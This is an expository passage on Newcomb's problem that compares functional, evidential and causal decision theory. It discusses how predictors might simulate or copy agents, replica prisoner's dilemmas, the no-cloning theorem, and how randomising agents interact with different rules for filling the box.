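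In a comment on the essay, Abram Demski proposed a more definite standard. He said the best policy is the one with the highest expected payoff before the agent observes anything, according to the probabilities that define the problem. MacAskill had objected that this would make people ignore what they learn. In his example, someone who expected to prefer avocado sandwiches to hummus ones, but tasted both and preferred hummus, would still have to order avocado. Demski replied that a policy can specify a different choice for each thing the agent might learn, so the best policy is to order whichever sandwich one turns out to prefer.

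This works for sandwiches, and it makes clear what it means for one policy to do better than another. But a defender of CDT doesn't have to judge individual acts by the same standard. MacAskill prefers to evaluate acts and dispositions separately. He thinks, for example, that defecting in a prisoner's dilemma can be the right act even when it is best to be the sort of person who cooperates.

### Watching the agent, running it or reading its code

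A predictor who can only observe an agent's outputs must treat it as a black box in the strictest sense, but a finite list of past choices is compatible with many policies. For example, someone who has turned down fifty small bonuses might still take both boxes when the stakes are higher. The agent also plays Newcomb's problem only once, so the predictor has never seen how it responds to that problem.

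The predictor can learn what the agent will choose by running the agent's program. The predictor doesn't have to understand the program, but it does have to provide the right input and wait for the program to finish.

A predictor that reads the code may not have to wait for it to run. If the code always ends by returning "one box", the predictor can see this without running it. But Rice's theorem implies that no general procedure can correctly determine, for every possible program, whether it will return "one box". Code also reveals how the agent reasons, which is the information an unfair predictor needs.

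Partial knowledge of how an agent works may be enough to predict its choices well. Soares and Fallenstein imagine an artificial agent playing a prisoner's dilemma against its own programmers, who know it well enough to predict with 90% accuracy whether it will cooperate.

In the program form of Newcomb's problem, the predictor runs the agent, but Yudkowsky and Soares also allow a predictor that relies on a mental model or notes on scratch paper. They compare the agent and the predictor's model of it to two working calculators, possibly of different designs. Anyone who sees one calculator give 7,336 as the sum of 6,288 and 1,048 can be fairly sure the other will give the same answer. If the model is imperfect or the agent is partly random, the connection between the two weakens but does not disappear.

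EDT's recommendation depends on how accurate the prediction is, regardless of the predictor's method, and CDT recommends two-boxing in any case. But in FDT, the method can change the recommendation. MacAskill points out that most ways of predicting a choice don't involve running or representing the agent's decision function. The predictor might know only that Scots tend to one-box and the English tend to two-box, or might have painted the transparent box in the agent's favourite colour to make it harder to leave behind. On the most natural reading, FDT treats these correlations as merely statistical and recommends taking both boxes. The same would apply to Neal's predictor, which sorts people into groups.

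Demski suggested that defenders of FDT could accept two-boxing in such cases. MacAskill thinks the theory would then lose much of its appeal, because the case for one-boxing never seemed to depend on whether the predictor used a simulation. This is a good objection to anyone who one-boxes because previous one-boxers became rich, but a weaker one to someone who one-boxes because the predictor's model and the agent must give the same answer.

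MacAskill also argues that FDT draws an arbitrary line. If a physical process, like the smoking lesion, both inclines people to one-box and causes money to be in the opaque box, FDT recommends taking both boxes. If the process instead affects the money only through a person who examines it, works out who will one-box and fills the boxes accordingly, FDT presumably recommends one-boxing. There are many cases between these two, in which the person understands less and less of what they are doing, so at some point a tiny change must reverse the recommendation.

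Defenders of FDT reply that other theories also have tipping points. CDT's recommendation can change when a small shift in probability makes one causal explanation slightly more likely than another. Defenders can give a similar answer for FDT if the agent is merely unsure what kind of process it faces. Let d be the probability that the prediction depends on the agent's decision function and is certain to match the agent's choice. With probability 1 − d, the choice has no connection with the contents of the box.

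FDT's advantage for one-boxing = d × 1,000,000 − 1,000

The recommendation changes at d = 0.001, where the two options are equally good, so the choice matters very little near that value. This doesn't fully answer MacAskill, because an agent might know every detail of a borderline process and still have no way to decide whether it counts as a predictor.

### When two systems run the same function

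FDT also needs to explain when the predictor's model and the agent are computing the same function. Identical code is too strict a requirement, because a programmer could rename every variable without changing any of the answers. If `world()` fills the box by calling a differently written function, `agent2()`, the method in *What a reduction of “could” could look like* still works as long as the agent can prove that `agent2()` returns the same answer as `agent()`. But a commenter pointed out that an agent with limited resources might be able to prove something about one program and not about another that computes the same function. The agent may therefore be unable to discover that two programs always agree.

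Yudkowsky and Soares require what they call subjunctive dependence, which means roughly that the prediction would have been different if the agent's function had given a different answer. Requiring only that the answers match on this occasion would be too lenient, because a program that returns "one box" for everybody agrees with every one-boxer but would have returned the same answer for a two-boxer. Similarly, two calculators, one in Paris and one in Tokyo, might both happen to be pink, but the one in Tokyo would still be pink if the one in Paris had been green. By contrast, a scribe who copies down the Paris calculator's results would have written something different if the results had been different.

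A function's answer to a given input is a mathematical fact, and it is unclear how to work out what would follow if that fact were false. Kocurek notes in *Counterpossibles, Functional Decision Theory, and Artificial Agents* that even defenders of functional decision theory (FDT) admit they lack a satisfactory account of this. MacAskill says FDT is a "promissory note" until they provide one.

Levinstein and Soares (2020), in *Cheating Death in Damascus*, explain that several systems can implement the same function, and that an agent following FDT imagines them all changing together. Schwarz argues that this includes too many systems. He imagines someone deciding whether to have children, who knows that having them would make their life miserable. They have reason to believe that their father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT recommended against having children, they would probably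 never have been born, and they would rather exist miserably than not exist. FDT therefore recommends having children, and people who follow it in this situation live much worse lives than those who follow CDT.

A commenter objected that the story is inconsistent if the match between generations is perfect. Each ancestor has children only because the previous generation faced the same choice, but the chain must begin with someone who had no such reason. Schwarz answered that he meant the match to be likely rather than certain, which removes the contradiction. He suggests that agents could instead suppose only that they themselves are the kind who make a particular choice. That supposition would plausibly still cover a predictor who models the individual agent, but not a parent who happened to use the same theory.

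MacAskill doubts there is a fact about which function a physical system computes. He describes a foreign calculator that works like an ordinary one, except that it shows a minus sign on positive answers and omits it from negative ones. If the minus sign has its usual meaning, the foreign calculator works out the answer and then negates it. If its users take the minus sign to mark positive numbers, the two calculators run the same algorithm and differ only in notation. MacAskill thinks the physical facts don't favour either description. So whether a predictor has run the agent's algorithm, and therefore what FDT advises, depends on an arbitrary choice of interpretation.

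One response is that the foreign calculator's display still depends on the same sum, even if it reverses the sign. Similarly, a predictor could use a simulation that displays "both" whenever the copy takes one box. As long as the predictor knows about the reversal, it will still place the million correctly. A difference in notation alone therefore doesn't stop the money from depending on the choice.

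MacAskill's broader worry is harder to answer. Most accounts of physical computation match the states of a system to the steps of a computation, and there are usually many ways to do this. Some process in the US economy might happen to match the agent's decision function. An agent following FDT would then have to imagine the economy changing along with its choice of boxes, even though the economy is clearly irrelevant to the decision. A satisfactory account would have to rule out such accidental matches.

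Yudkowsky and Soares say they take no position on what computations ultimately are, and that they speak of a shared function only to simplify the explanation. Other defenders reply that we need facts about computation anyway, for example to tell whether an organism is suffering, if that depends on what its brain computes. Demski adds that EDT has serious problems of its own when the agent is a computer program that can prove too much about its own actions. These replies show that the difficulty is not unique to FDT, but we can work out what EDT and CDT recommend in Newcomb's problem without first deciding which systems compute the same function.

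The uncertainty is smallest when the predictor runs an exact duplicate of the agent on the same kind of hardware. Any interpretation of one system then fits the other equally well, so someone could deny that they run the same function only by insisting on interpreting them differently.

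## Copying the agent and its surroundings

In *Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem* (1979), David Lewis described a simple way to predict a choice. The predictor makes a replica of the agent, puts it in a replica of the agent's situation, and sees whether it takes the $1,000. A living person who matched the agent atom for atom would be one good replica. Lewis also allowed a working scale model, a pattern of bits in a computer, or even beads on an abacus, as long as the replica's states correspond systematically to the agent's.

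### A prisoner's dilemma between replicas

Lewis, who defended CDT, used replicas to argue that a prisoner's dilemma is really two Newcomb problems side by side. Two prisoners sit apart, each with a transparent box containing $1,000. Each can take the $1,000 or leave it, and a prisoner who leaves it causes the other to receive $1,000,000. Leaving the money is cooperating, and taking it is defecting. The table shows what one prisoner receives, with the matching part of Newcomb's problem in brackets.

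| | Other prisoner leaves their $1,000 (predictor forecast one-boxing) | Other prisoner takes their $1,000 (predictor forecast two-boxing) |
|---|---|---|
| Prisoner leaves the $1,000 (agent takes only the opaque box) | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Prisoner takes the $1,000 (agent takes both boxes) | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

The other prisoner faces the same table with the roles reversed. If both leave the $1,000, they get $1,000,000 each, and if both take it, they get $1,000 each.

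Steven Brams had already noticed that the payoffs match, and in *Newcomb's Problem and Prisoners' Dilemma* (1975) he described the prisoner's dilemma as a symmetrical version of Newcomb's problem. Lewis went on to argue that the other prisoner's choice can stand in for the prediction. In both problems, the agent's choice has no effect on whether the million arrives. As long as that holds, he said, the prediction can come before, during or after the choice, and nobody even has to make one. A machine could pay out the million automatically, depending on the result of some process from which an observer could have predicted the choice. Watching a replica is one such process, and the easiest replica to find is another person in the same position, such as a fellow prisoner.

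Lewis showed that EDT and CDT can disagree even when the other prisoner is a poor replica of the agent. Let a be the probability that the two prisoners choose alike given that the agent takes the $1,000, and b the probability that they choose alike given that the agent leaves it.

EDT value of leaving the $1,000 = b × 1,000,000

EDT value of taking it = (1 − a) × 1,000,000 + 1,000

Leaving the money has the higher value when a + b is more than 1.001, that is, when the average of a and b is above 0.5005. This is the same threshold as in Newcomb's problem.

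Very slight evidence that the two prisoners are similar can be enough for EDT to favour cooperating. Suppose, following a model of Neal's, that a prisoner's knowledge of people like the two of them amounts to having seen 20 earlier cases, ten of cooperation and ten of defection. If this prisoner cooperates, that counts as one more case of cooperation, and the probability that the other will cooperate rises from 0.5 to about 0.524. If this prisoner defects, it falls to about 0.476. EDT then favours cooperating by roughly $46,600. It would continue to favour cooperating until the prisoner's knowledge amounted to about 1,000 evenly divided cases, because one more case would then hardly change the probability.

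Lewis would take the $1,000, however reliable the replica and however certain he was that the two of them would choose alike. He gave the usual reason for two-boxing. He thought that cooperating with a like-minded partner and one-boxing rest on the same view, and that this view is mistaken.

Leslie thinks Lewis's own points count against Lewis's view. Leslie imagines a universe with two matching halves and a perfect double in the other half, who is bound to throw a stone whenever Leslie throws one. Leslie can get a bird killed there just by throwing a stone in the right way here. Leslie calls this "quasi-causing", and says it isn't true causation but is just as good for making sure things get done. Lewis could reply that it lets Leslie be sure the bird will die but not make sure of it, since a stone thrown here never touches the bird. The example does remove any doubt about the replica's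 reliability, so the only remaining disagreement is whether causation matters.

Other critics deny that the two problems are the same. In *There are replicas and replicas*, Céspedes (2013) defended Lewis against an article by Bermúdez. In 2018, Bermúdez argued that a prisoner by definition knows nothing about the other's choice, whereas Newcomb's agent must think that the prediction probably matches their own choice. Neal considers this a dispute about terminology that doesn't help either prisoner decide what to do. After all, a prisoner can have no news of the other's choice and still know that the two of them think alike.

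Neal's own reservation is that a fellow prisoner doesn't predict anyone in particular. If two embezzlers, Alice and Sue, are similar because they belong to the same population, Sue is just as good a replica of Mary, a third embezzler of the same type. Neal therefore compares the prisoner's dilemma to the impersonal Newcomb problem, in which the predictor makes one forecast for everybody. A predictor can also make a and b equal by randomising, but the prisoners can't. If a is 0.9 and b is 0.2, the average is 0.55. Under EDT, leaving the $1,000 then has an expected value of $200,000, and taking it has an expected value of $101,000. In the matching Newcomb problem, the agent would have to give up a certain $1,000 despite an 80% probability that the opaque box is empty. Neal wonders how many supporters of EDT would really do this.

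These reservations apply to replicas that happen to exist already. A replica that the predictor builds from measurements of a person can predict that person's choice far more reliably than a fellow prisoner's choice can.

### Why near-perfect accuracy seems to require a copy

A predictor that sorts people into groups can improve by using more facts about them, but once those facts include the strengths of individual connections between brain cells, no two people belong to the same group. Neal argues that records of how other people chose are then of little help, and that the predictor has to know how a brain with those connections would work. To be right 99.99% of the time, it would have to simulate the agent's thoughts in detail, because some people's choice could depend on whether a particular memory surfaces or whether their pencil lead breaks in the middle of a calculation.

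Aaronson makes the same point with the example of an agent who daydreams in front of the boxes. The predictor's confidence irritates the agent and reminds them of a patronising counsellor at a childhood summer camp who once lectured them about hiding candy bars. The agent decides to choose by counting the letters in the camp's name, the counsellor's name and the words "candy bar". The total is 27, an odd number, so the agent takes one box. To foresee this, the predictor would have had to know about the camp, the counsellor and the candy, and that the agent would think of them.

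Aaronson calls the task of predicting the agent's choice "you-complete" because the choice could depend on any fact about the agent. He borrows the term from computer science, where a problem is complete for a class of problems if a method of solving it could be used to solve all the others. He argues that anyone who can reliably predict how many boxes you will take should be able to predict everything else about you. Aaronson (2013), in *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine*, adds that if two things both respond to every situation exactly as you would, it's hard to say why one is you and the other is only a model.

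One reader of the original post doubted that people can base a choice on just any feature of their experience, because their powers of thought are limited. Aaronson then restated the claim more carefully, saying that the predictor has to foresee the choice and anything about the agent or the surroundings that might affect it.

That might not be much for many people. Yudkowsky made this objection in a comment on *Formalizing Newcomb's*, a post by cousin_it (2009). He argued that people are strongly attached to their opinions about Newcomb's problem, so their choices may not be very hard to predict. If someone has an understandable reason for their choice, a rough model of their thinking is enough to predict it. We use such models whenever we imagine how a friend would react to something. One of Aaronson's readers similarly argued that if Aaronson's solution to the problem ever became famous,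 the predictor would only need to check whether the agent had heard of it and agreed with it.

Both sides can be right, because they have different levels of accuracy in mind. Suppose that 95% of agents hold a firm opinion, which the predictor always identifies, and that it can only guess at random for the other 5%. It will be right 97.5% of the time without copying anyone. To be right 99.99% of the time by this method, no more than one agent in 5,000 could be undecided. Agents who knew they were undecided would also put the chance of a correct forecast of their own choice at only 50%, so EDT would join CDT in recommending both boxes. A rough description of each agent could therefore explain an impressive record, but the predictor would need something closer to a copy for that record to be good evidence about people who might start counting letters.

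### What the copy must share with the original

In Neal's version, the agent spends a short time in an examination room, where the predictor makes very detailed measurements of their brain and body. A powerful computer then simulates the agent's deliberation, and the predictor fills the boxes according to the result before the agent enters the deliberation room. For the simulated choice to match the real one, the simulated and real deliberations have to share several things.

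- The copy needs the agent's internal state, including any memories, habits and moods that could affect the choice. The measurements must also leave the original much as it was. If the scan gave the agent a headache that the copy didn't have, the two might part ways.
- The copy needs the same room. If the agent will have paper and a pencil with a weak lead, so must the copy.
- Every later input has to be the same too, and has to arrive at the same point in the agent's thinking. A noise that interrupts one of them halfway through an argument and the other just after it could lead to different choices.
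- The copy has to finish first. The simulation must therefore run faster than real life, although a clock on the simulated wall has to show the time that the real agent will later see.

If the computer were too slow, the predictor could instead slow down time for the agent on the way to the deliberation room, for example with a strong gravitational field. Neal notes that current physics allows this, though it would be utterly impractical. In the usual story the copy must finish first, because the predictor needs the result to fill the box before the agent deliberates. Lewis would not have required this, since in his view a replica can choose at the same time as the original or later.

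The predictor isolates the room because it must match every later input. It can measure the furniture in advance, but not a phone call that nobody has made yet, so it must either keep such inputs out or predict them too. Another of Aaronson's readers pointed out that an agent might ask a few friends for advice. The predictor would then have to simulate the friends, and perhaps the people who had influenced them, and so on through much of humanity. Aaronson was willing to imagine a predictor that could simulate a person's whole environment. Sealing the room is more modest, because the predictor then has to simulate only one person and the contents of one room.

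A perfect seal may be impossible, and Neal observes that a perfect simulation would then be impossible too. How much this matters depends on the agent. The faint rumble of a passing lorry is unlikely to change the mind of someone who has defended two-boxing for 30 years, but it might start a new train of thought in someone still undecided.

### The no-cloning theorem

Under classical physics, the predictor could in principle measure the position and velocity of every molecule in the agent as precisely as it liked, without disturbing any of them, and calculate what would happen next. Quantum physics doesn't allow this. By the no-cloning theorem, no physical procedure can turn one system in an arbitrary, unknown quantum state into two systems in that state.

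The simplest case is a qubit, the quantum counterpart of a computer bit. A qubit can be in state 0, state 1 or a combination of the two. Two numbers, α and β, describe how much of each state the combination contains and determine the probabilities that a measurement will give 0 or 1. The measurement gives only one of those results and destroys the rest of the information, so nobody can find α and β by measuring a single qubit.

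A machine also could not copy the qubit without measuring it. Suppose the machine copies definite states, turning 0 into a pair of 0s and 1 into a pair of 1s. Quantum states change linearly, so when the machine is given a combination of 0 and 1, it must act on each part separately and add the results.

What the machine produces = α(00) + β(11)

Two genuine copies = α²(00) + αβ(01) + αβ(10) + β²(11)

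The second line contains the mixed terms 01 and 10 and the first doesn't, so the two can agree only if α or β is zero. The machine can therefore copy a qubit that is definitely 0 or definitely 1, but not a combination of both.

The theorem still lets people copy ordinary information, such as a book or a computer file. As Aaronson explains, it also doesn't apply to a quantum state that someone knows how to prepare, because they can prepare it again. Quantum teleportation can recreate an unknown state in another place, but it destroys the original, so it wouldn't help a predictor who needs both a copy to watch and an agent to offer the boxes to. Most importantly, the theorem prohibits only exact copies of the full quantum state, and a predictor may not need that much detail.

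If an agent's choice did depend on a state that nobody can copy, the agent could be deterministic and still unpredictable. *Constructor Theory of Probability* (2015) derives a general result of this kind within constructor theory, which describes physics in terms of which tasks are possible or impossible. If the laws of physics forbid copying certain sets of states, they also rule out a device that always predicts the results of certain measurements, even if the laws are deterministic.

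Researchers have proposed using this in copy-protected quantum software, which would let its owner compute a function but not copy the program. According to Aaronson, work on the idea has shown that, at least in a few special cases, a physical object can respond to the world in interesting ways while hiding the information needed to predict its future responses. An agent built this way would be a black box that nobody could copy.

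### Whether human choices depend on states that nobody can copy

People are also hard to copy for many ordinary reasons, but future technology might overcome any merely practical obstacle, for example with tiny robots that scan the brain from the inside. Only a law of physics could rule out copying for good. Aaronson therefore thinks the no-cloning theorem may be needed, although he recalls someone joking that invoking it is overkill.

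Aaronson asks whether a machine could scan someone's brain, leave them unharmed, and from then on give accurate probabilities for everything they might do. He regards this as an open scientific question and explores one way the answer might be no. He imagines that some qubits, which he calls "freebits", have been in an unknown state since the beginning of the universe. Nobody could learn such a state without disturbing it, so nobody could even put reliable probabilities on its effects. A freebit would therefore be less predictable than a quantum coin flip, whose odds are known.

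A freebit could influence a choice through a chain of small events. An electron in the brain absorbs a single particle of light, which slightly shifts a few molecules near a channel that helps control whether a nerve cell fires. The channel opens, the cell fires, other cells fire in response, and eventually the person takes one box instead of two.

For the idea to work, the chain has to be fairly quick. Aaronson suggests that a ten-second delay would be fine but a year would be too long. The particle must not leave other traces that a predictor could read instead. Its state must also not come from anything large enough to measure without disturbing it. If the light came from a laser in the next room, for example, the predictor could examine the laser.

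Aaronson considers the faint radiation left over from the early universe, which reaches us all the time, but he sees two problems with it. It was released about 380,000 years after the Big Bang, so it is unclear how a state from the very beginning could have survived in it. It also wouldn't reach someone deep in a mine, and being there presumably doesn't make a person easier to predict. A well-sealed deliberation room might keep the radiation out too, at least while the agent was deciding. Aaronson presents all of this as an idea worth testing and says he remains sceptical of it.

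On the opposing view, the brain has what Aaronson calls a "clean digital abstraction layer". Its large-scale states would be measurable, would contain everything relevant to memory and thinking, and would change as a digital computation does. Microscopic events would affect them only as random noise with known probabilities. A predictor could copy those states and ignore the rest, much as someone can copy a printed page without recording the position of every molecule of ink.

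This view has considerable support. Aaronson himself finds the evidence overwhelming that the brain stores and processes information classically at the scale that most interests neuroscientists. But nobody knows how often microscopic events change the outcome. Aaronson cites the neuroscientist Haim Sompolinsky, who doubts that such events play a part in thinking but says that current knowledge can't rule it out. Another neuroscientist, Christof Koch, says it is unknown how much of the apparent randomness of nerve cells comes from quantum events and how much from the ordinary jostling of molecules.

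The answer matters less for Newcomb's problem than for the wider question of whether minds can be copied. The predictor has to foresee only one choice, and one photon seems unlikely to change the choice of someone with a settled opinion. Freebits would therefore limit the predictor's accuracy mainly with people who are nearly undecided.

Neal (2006), in *Puzzles of Anthropic Reasoning Resolved Using Full Non-indexical Conditioning*, warned that accurate simulation may be impossible in principle if quantum effects are crucial to how the brain works. In the 2026 paper, Neal tentatively takes a position between the two views. It is probably possible in principle to measure and simulate a person well enough to create someone very like them. For some people, though, the simulated person would have a significant chance of choosing differently, because the decision might depend on fine details of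 a memory, or on exactly how strongly or how soon they reacted to a passing thought.

Whether such errors spoil the problem depends on how they arise. Neal's 2006 paper compares two cases. In one, the simulation is excellent, but a careless assistant sometimes puts the wrong amount in the box. These mistakes have nothing to do with who the agent is, so agents have no reason to doubt that the predictor's record applies to them. In the other, the simulation goes wrong whenever the agent thinks of one particular argument. An agent who has just thought of that argument might reasonably suspect that the prediction is wrong, however good the predictor's overall record. Neal holds that errors of this second kind would undermine the problem, but that a fairly high rate of careless mistakes would not. A copy that fails only with hesitant or unusually sensitive people is closer to the second case,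 at least for agents who recognise themselves as such.

These difficulties do not arise if the agent is a program on an ordinary digital computer. The hardware depends on quantum physics, but engineers design it so that anyone can copy the program's state exactly. If the program's surroundings are also artificial, with no camera or other link to the outside world, the predictor can copy those too. It can then run the duplicate on a faster computer and know the choice with certainty before the original "enters" its deliberation room. Neal finds this case interesting but distinct from the standard problem, which is about how human beings should decide, and doubts that the right choice must be the same in both. It is also unclear whether two computers running the same program in identical surroundings would produce two conscious beings or only one.

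## Determinism, and what happens when the agent flips a coin

A predictor can copy an agent and its room, then watch what the copy does. This shows what the agent will do only if the agent is deterministic. If chance plays a part in the choice, even an exact copy can choose differently.

Suppose an agent and its copy each one-box with probability p, independently of each other. Their choices match if both take one box or both take two.

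Probability that agent and copy choose alike = p² + (1 − p)²

If the agent makes one of its two choices with probability p = 0.9, a perfect copy that randomizes independently matches it with probability 0.82. With p = 0.5 the probability is 0.5, so the copy predicts no better than a guess. The agent has to be nearly, but not strictly, deterministic for a copy to predict it reliably. For a single copy to predict correctly 99.99% of the time, the agent must make its less likely choice no more than about once in 20,000 occasions.

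### The agent, the world and what a predictor can find out

A world is deterministic if its complete state at one time, together with its laws, settles everything that happens later. An agent can be deterministic without living in such a world. A pocket calculator gives the same answers even when atoms around it decay randomly, because its designers made sure that single atoms don't affect its output.

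It is not always obvious whether the randomness belongs to the agent or to its surroundings. Someone who one-boxes only if a Geiger counter clicks is not deterministic if we treat the counter as part of them. If we treat the click as something they observe, they follow a fixed rule and the randomness is in their surroundings. Either way, the predictor can't forecast the choice without forecasting the click.

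Being predictable in practice is also different from being deterministic. Neal describes an agent who takes one box if the digits of their phone number add up to an even number. Few people know offhand whether theirs do, so to the agent this is about as good as tossing a coin. But the result isn't random, and a predictor who could accurately simulate the agent's thoughts might foresee it. Conversely, Aaronson's freebits, if they exist, could make people unpredictable even though they obey entirely mechanical laws.

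How well a predictor can foresee the toss of an ordinary coin depends largely on what it can measure. A commenter on *How to formalize predictors*, an online post about agents who toss coins in Newcomb's problem, distinguished several cases. A mind reader who knows only what is in the agent's head knows before the toss only that the odds are even. A "Laplace demon" who tracks the agent's hand and the air currents knows how an ordinary coin will land, but not a quantum one. A being that has already watched the whole history of the universe, and is now replaying it, knows how both will land. That being doesn't count as a non-magical predictor, because it learned the result from the toss itself.

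Constructor Theory's *Newcomb’s Paradox*, a short essay, considers an automaton that chooses by measuring the spin of a particle in a combination of the two possible results. A perfect predictor of that choice would violate quantum mechanics. The essay contrasts this with a creative person, whose new idea nobody can know before someone has had it. The predictor can simulate the person, let the simulation have the idea first, and see what it leads to. Simulating the automaton helps less, because the simulated measurement may give a different result from the real one.

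The predictor might still know the probabilities, as physicists do for the decay of a radioactive atom. When a reader objected that quantum randomness would defeat the predictor, Aaronson replied that the predictor needs only the probabilities. Whether the probabilities are enough depends on how the predictor uses them.

### Learning the outcome or a sample

*How to formalize predictors* lists what the predictor might learn about an agent who tosses a coin. It might learn the odds, p. It might learn a sample, which is a choice drawn independently with the same odds, as when it watches one copy of the agent toss its own coin. Or it might learn the outcome of the agent's own toss.

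Leslie imagines a predictor who always knows the outcome. The agent has faced the boxes 20,000 times, deciding at the last moment and often as randomly as possible. Each time, the opaque box has contained a message from a "Professor Laplace", who had predicted the choice correctly. With such a predictor, an agent receives $1,000,000 whenever they take one box and $1,000 whenever they take both.

Average payoff = p × 1,000,000 + (1 − p) × 1,000 = 1,000 + 999,000p

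If the predictor sees only a sample, it can be wrong in both directions.

| Sample | Agent's choice | Probability | Payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| One box | One box | p² | $1,000,000 |
| One box | Both boxes | p(1 − p) | $1,001,000 |
| Both boxes | One box | p(1 − p) | $0 |
| Both boxes | Both boxes | (1 − p)² | $1,000 |

The expected payoff is again 1,000 + 999,000p dollars. An agent who tosses a fair coin therefore averages $500,500 with either predictor, although one is always right and the other is right only half the time.

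The averages match because the agent's winnings are the sum of the opaque box's contents, which depend only on the prediction, and the extra $1,000, which depends only on the choice. The average of a sum is the sum of the averages, whether or not the two are correlated. So the link between prediction and choice affects the predictor's accuracy but not the agent's average winnings.

Tossing a coin therefore doesn't solve the puzzle. Judged ex ante, each increase in p raises the average payoff, so the best policy is to one-box for certain. CDT still treats the contents of the opaque box as settled, so it favors lowering p, with each reduction of 10 percentage points worth another $100. As Neal notes, EDT recommends p = 1 and CDT recommends p = 0, so they still disagree even though the predictor's accuracy may be as low as 0.5.

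In other problems, the best policy can depend on whether the predictor gets an independent sample of the agent's random choice or its actual outcome. *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* (2024) discusses an agent who can buy one of two boxes or neither. The predictor simulates the agent and puts $3 in a box that the simulated agent leaves behind. If the agent and the simulation can randomise independently, the best policy is to pick a box at random, because it contains the money half the time and so is worth $1.50 on average, more than its price. If their random choices always match, any box the agent buys is empty, so the best policy is to buy nothing. The payoff here depends on whether the two choices match, unlike in Newcomb's problem.

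*How to formalize predictors* favours giving the predictor a sample of the agent's decision. A predictor who must know the actual outcome has to foresee every source of randomness the agent might use, which the post considers too much to demand. With samples, game theorists can also drop the predictor and describe a one-player game in which the player makes the decision twice, once to fill the box and once to collect the money. The same method works when both boxes are transparent, if the sample is the choice the agent would make on seeing both boxes full.

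### When the predictor learns the odds

The usual rules specify what the predictor does if it expects one-boxing or two-boxing, but not what it does if it learns only that the agent has, say, a 70% chance of taking one box. We need another rule for filling the opaque box in that case, and the agent's best policy depends on which rule we choose.

| When the predictor fills the opaque box | Agent's average payoff | Best policy |
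|---|---|---|
| With probability p | 1,000 + 999,000p | p = 1, for $1,000,000 |
| If p is at least 0.5 | 1,001,000 − 1,000p if p is at least 0.5; otherwise 1,000 − 1,000p | p = 0.5, for $1,000,500 |
| Unless two-boxing is certain | 1,001,000 − 1,000p if p is above 0; $1,000 if p = 0 | None |
| Only if one-boxing is certain | $1,000,000 if p = 1; otherwise 1,000 − 1,000p | p = 1, for $1,000,000 |

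Aaronson's rule is to fill the box with probability p, which gives the same results as taking a sample. A predictor who knows the odds can always draw a sample at random.

An agent can exploit a predictor that fills the box whenever p is at least 0.5, though the rule seems natural because it amounts to forecasting the likelier choice. Someone who one-boxes unless two quantum coins both land tails has p = 0.75. They always find the million, and a quarter of the time they take the extra $1,000 as well, so they average $1,000,250. Someone who decides with a single coin has p = 0.5 and averages $1,000,500, and the predictor's forecast is right only half the time. If the rule required p to be strictly above 0.5, there would be no best policy. An agent with p = 0.51 would average $1,000,490 and one with p = 0.501 would average $1,000,499, but no agent could reach $1,000,500.

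The same thing happens, more strikingly, if the predictor fills the box whenever there is any chance the agent will one-box. An agent who one-boxes once in a thousand times averages $1,000,999. One who does so once in a million times averages a tenth of a cent less than $1,001,000. The average keeps rising as the chance of one-boxing shrinks, but drops to $1,000 when the chance is zero.

*How to formalize predictors* takes this as a reason not to let the predictor learn p at all. A commenter replied that a decision theory can rank the available policies even if none of them is best, or confine itself to problems that have a best policy. The reply seems fair, especially when the agent can get within a tenth of a cent of the limit. The rule is strange because it requires the predictor to distinguish a chance of zero from a chance of one in a trillion. A predictor who estimated p from any fixed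 number of samples couldn't do this. With such a predictor, the agent's average payoff would be a polynomial in p, which has no sudden jumps and always reaches a maximum somewhere from 0 to 1.

Policies that exploit the predictor can also be hard to stick to. An agent who has settled on p = 0.5, and knows that the predictor fills the box for such agents, can be sure that the million is there. Taking both boxes would then pay $500 more on average than tossing the coin. Decision theorists call a policy ratifiable if it still looks best when you assume you have adopted it, so this policy is not ratifiable.

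A program that learns by trial and error can run into the same trouble. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) reports a result by Bell and colleagues about programs that estimate the reward from each action, in environments that respond to the program's policy. Such programs can settle only on a ratifiable policy, and may fail to settle on the best one. Suppose a program starts with p = 0.5 and always finds the million. It learns that two-boxing pays $1,000 more, so it two-boxes more often, p falls below 0.5 and the predictor stops filling the box. Two-boxing still pays $1,000 more than one-boxing, so the program has no reason to return to one-boxing half the time.

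### Nozick's rule against randomising

Nozick excluded such randomising in the first endnote of his 1969 article. Under his rule, the predictor leaves the opaque box empty if it expects the agent to randomise consciously, for example by tossing a coin or by letting the choice depend on whether the next object they see is blue. An agent who tosses a fair coin under this rule gets nothing half the time and $1,000 the other half. They would do better to take both boxes outright, and far better to take only the opaque one.

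Neal calls this an "unmotivated restriction". He argues that people commonly randomise in games, and that it would be odd to leave the box empty for anyone who used logarithms while deliberating. He also thinks randomising seldom makes a difference in the standard problem, because the usual arguments favour one act or the other, and someone who found them equally good could pick one without tossing a coin.

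Other people have disagreed about whether such a rule is fair. Some think it is as unfair as penalising everyone who follows a particular decision theory. Others think that an agent that can randomise also chooses the probabilities, so a predictor that responds to them is responding to behaviour, as it does when it responds to a forecast of one-boxing.

The second view seems right about rules that depend only on p, since those rules still treat the agent as a black box. Nozick's rule doesn't quite fit this description, because it applies only to people who randomise consciously. Two agents might each have an even chance of one-boxing, one because she tosses a coin and the other because he dithers until some random disturbance in his brain settles the matter. They are equally unpredictable, but the rule applies only to the first. Someone who waits to see a blue object, on the other hand, might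 be easy to predict if the predictor knows what is in the room.

A rule against unpredictable choices would be easier to justify. No predictor can forecast a fair quantum coin with better than 50% accuracy, so none can be 99% accurate about agents who choose by tossing one. If the problem stipulates high accuracy for every agent, it has to exclude such coins. Assuming that the agent is deterministic and has no outside source of randomness excludes them directly, without needing a penalty.

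### Agents who know their own odds

Randomising also creates a problem for the EDT calculation, even when the predictor's overall record is good. According to Neal, the calculation can use R only if, given everything the agent knows while deliberating, the probability that the prediction is correct is R whether they one-box or two-box.

In his example, everybody randomises. Half the population one-boxes with probability 0.8 and the other half with probability 0.2. The predictor can tell the halves apart, and forecasts one-boxing for the first and two-boxing for the second. In a population of 1,000, about 500 people take one box, 400 from the first half and 100 from the second, and the predictor is right about the 400. It is also right about 400 of the 500 who take both boxes. Its accuracy is therefore R = 0.8 for both one-boxers and two-boxers.

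An agent who has decided to one-box with probability 0.8 can work out that the predictor forecast one-boxing and that the million is in the box. The prediction is then correct with probability 1 if they take one box and probability 0 if they take both. Neither probability is 0.8, so Neal's condition fails. EDT values one-boxing at $1,000,000 and two-boxing at $1,001,000, so it agrees with CDT.

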